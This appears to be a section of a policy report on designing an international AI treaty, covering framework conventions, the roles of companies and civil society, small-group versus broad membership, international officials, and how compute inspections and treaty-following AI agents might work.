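### A framework first, limits later

A framework convention sets out general aims and creates a regular meeting of its members, who then negotiate binding limits in separate protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for AI. It would cover sharing AI's benefits as well as reducing its risks, which gives countries without an AI industry a reason to join. It would have no inspectors or sanctions at first. All states could help write the convention, while a smaller group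 might go ahead with a protocol on the most dangerous systems.

The environmental precedents are mixed. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, but governments agreed on cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol. The 1992 climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified. Busby (2015), in *Are states losing control to IOs?*, describes how little the climate convention's secretariat could do. Researchers who compared it with eight other environmental secretariats found that it had the least freedom to act. For much of the 2000s, the yearly climate conferences were largely a formality because powerful states, including the United States and China, opposed international action.

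A framework therefore risks taking years without limiting anything. Its supporters can reply that if an accident suddenly made governments willing to act, they would already have a forum and agreed definitions. The seismologists' early work on the test ban partly supports this, but a convention that only held meetings would not prepare governments as well as the seismologists' trials did.

### Companies, scientists and campaigners

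Any of these negotiations could involve people from outside government. An adviser answers questions but may never see the bargaining. An observer sees at least some of it, and a participant with a vote can help decide the result.

**Frontier developers**, the companies that train the most capable models, hold much of the evidence inspectors would need and have a lot to lose from inspections. The If Anyone Builds It draft would require the report on a medium-sized training run to include all the training code. Agency staff would get supervised access to the data and could ask for copies of the model at different stages of training.

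The usual argument against giving companies a vote is that they would shape the rules to suit themselves. Intelsat's history gives an example. AT&T, the telephone company that normally negotiated directly with foreign governments, was planning its own satellite network. It preferred medium-altitude satellites, which were closer to being ready but needed expensive ground stations, and it had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The American government wanted to reach those countries, so it took charge of the talks and chose a different kind of satellite. It still used the industry's knowledge through COMSAT, where telecommunications carriers held six of the 15 board seats.

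For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project in Geneva, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts about who should take part in AI governance. The experts rated companies lowest overall, mainly because of their profit motive and lack of transparency. Ebner and colleagues still recommend involving companies, but through the engineers who build the models rather than through lobbyists. Engineers can explain what an inspection would reveal, but they also have their employer's secrets to protect. Trial inspections, like those in the chemical industry, would test the engineers' claims better than a survey can.

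**Scientists** outside the companies can judge whether a proposed limit makes technical sense, but they would not be neutral advisers on MIRI's drafts, which restrict research as well as training. The agency could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so the treaty would restrict many of the best-qualified advisers. Concern for their careers and freedom to publish would give them a personal interest in calling a research ban unnecessary, even if they were right.

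**Civil society groups** often know more than negotiators about human rights and about how a technology affects people. They need to protect their independence and their freedom to criticise the result, but confidentiality rules may limit that freedom. Experts surveyed by Ebner and colleagues considered civil society groups and academics the most trustworthy, but thought they had too little power to affect outcomes.

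Global health organisations have given outsiders more formal roles. When governments created the UN's AIDS programme in the 1990s, international officials got activists onto its board, though without full votes. The Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, lets civil society and private-sector representatives vote, but donor governments are still powerful there. Busby writes that after audits found recipients had diverted a modest amount of money, American pressure led the board to appoint a general manager, and the fund's director resigned. Campaigners with votes on an AI treaty's council probably could not stop the United States or China from getting its way on a matter it cared about, but observer status could still help them find out which government had weakened a clause.

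### Does starting small produce stricter treaties?

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) makes the best-known theoretical case for starting a treaty with a small group of states. In its formal model, states that want strict cooperation form a treaty first and admit less enthusiastic states over time. The treaty can then stay stricter than one that all the same states negotiate together from the start.

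A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose five states want limits of different strictness, rated 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, with 10 the strictest. If all five negotiate and decide by majority, they will settle around 6. If the three strictest states start alone, they will settle around 8. When the other two join, three of the five members will want to relax the limit, but they cannot if the treaty requires four votes to change it. The method only works if the two latecomers still prefer joining to staying out.

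Michael Gilligan (2004) replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that this result depends on every member having the same obligations. If the treaty lets members commit to different levels, strict states can keep their high standards while others join with lower ones. In the example, each of the five states could accept a different limit, and nobody would have to weaken the treaty to bring in the last two.

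Both works are mathematical models, so how well each applies to AI depends on how well its assumptions fit the facts. If MIRI is right about the danger, every country seems to need the same central limit on training, since one country with a looser limit could put everyone at risk. Other duties could vary. A country with no large data centres could just report its chip imports, while the United States and China accepted permanent inspectors and paid most of the costs. Wide membership would then be less likely to weaken inspections where they matter most.

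Starting with a small group of states would also be harder with AI than in the example, because the states keenest on a treaty, such as Norway and Finland, are not the ones with the most AI development to limit.

In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. About half have formal procedures for settling disputes. She argues that states choose such provisions to suit the problem they are trying to solve. In earlier work, she found that states often limit an agreement's duration or plan to renegotiate it when they are unsure how its benefits will turn out, much as Intelsat's founders did.

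If treaty provisions follow the problem so closely, the choice of negotiators may matter less than it seems. But her sample contains only agreements that states concluded, so it cannot show whether a different group would have reached agreement where negotiations failed, or whether the states that defined the problem left out others' concerns.

### International officials as designers

Staff of existing international organisations often help to design new ones. In *The Making of Global Governance*, the political scientist Tana Johnson reports that international officials took part in designing 65% of a random sample of 180 intergovernmental organisations. For organisations founded since the 1950s, the share ranged from about 55% to 80%, depending on the decade.

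Officials tend to design bodies that governments find harder to control. When they designed a body with little or no input from states, states were 46 percentage points less likely to hold oversight meetings at least once a year. Johnson's main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science. UN environment officials proposed such a body in 1985, but the United States and many other governments opposed it. In 1987 the Reagan administration designed one itself, but two UN organisations provided part of the money, so the United States could not control the panel simply by withholding its own funding. In 2002 the Bush administration campaigned abroad to replace the panel's American chair, and his Indian successor immediately criticised American environmental policy.

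Officials may not have caused the 46-point difference. Governments may let officials design the organisations that matter least to governments, and may also attend fewer of those organisations' meetings. Johnson statistically matched similar organisations and added detailed case studies, but matching cannot account for unmeasured differences. Johnson and Urpelainen (2014), in *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations*, found that officials gain discretion over design even when they openly oppose what states want. This makes it less likely that governments involve officials in design only when both sides already agree.

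Johnson expects officials to have much less influence when the subject is security or when highly capable states are negotiating. Talks on limiting advanced AI would meet both conditions. Busby suspects that officials quietly influence security organisations too, but he doubts that states are losing control, because states can cut budgets, replace staff or take an issue elsewhere. UN officials could therefore probably have more influence over an AI treaty's reporting rules or its help for poorer countries than over the vote on inspecting an American or Chinese data centre.

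### How inspecting AI would differ

At a two-day workshop in April 2026, researchers studied inspections using a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari found in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that two-party treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Treaties with more parties used international inspectors 47.4% of the time. International inspectors were eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras that run continuously.

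These figures suggest that a treaty between the United States and China would use national inspectors, while a larger treaty would be more likely to create an agency. They do not show that the number of parties causes this difference. Two rivals that distrust outsiders may choose a two-party treaty and also insist on seeing the evidence themselves. Some of the 99 mechanisms belong to the same treaty, so they are not all independent cases.

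Andersson Sundén and colleagues also seem to understate the precedent for a clause in the If Anyone Builds It draft that prohibits interference with other parties' satellites and similar means of monitoring. They report that only two-party treaties in their data contain such a clause, and conclude that it would be new in a multilateral AI treaty. But the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which had more than 20 parties, contains one, and so does the 1996 test ban treaty.

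The comparison with earlier inspections also has practical limits. A chemical inspector can test for sarin, but the same cluster of AI chips can train a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons, so inspectors would have to judge what a system can do. Staff with that skill would be hard to hire, because inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors would also have to keep revising their methods, because AI capabilities change substantially every six to 24 months.

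Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new agency that would continuously monitor power use, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. The trigger would be automatic because states are often unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful ally. But someone would have to decide what counts as unusual, and a low threshold would send inspectors to many data centres that were complying with the treaty. Continuous monitoring could also reveal more about a country's military computing than an occasional visit would, a danger that follows from Coe and Vaynman's argument.

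The If Anyone Builds It draft suggests checking some declared work by rerunning it at the agency's own facility. If inspectors could not establish what a group of AI chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. That rule puts the burden of proof on the country under inspection, so governments would probably fight hard over how much evidence is enough.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build their AI agents to refuse any instruction that would violate a chosen treaty. Other governments would have less need to monitor the agents intrusively, although they would still need proof that the safeguards in the software were genuine. The method would apply to agents already in use and would not reveal a secret training run.

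AI agents designed to follow treaties would also make vague treaty language riskier. Negotiators often agree on wording that each side can interpret differently, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on inspections in the NPT. Diplomats can leave such a disagreement unresolved for years, but an AI agent would have to choose an interpretation each time it acted. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses using the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation or creating a special body to decide. If governments created such a body, they would have to negotiate who sits on it.
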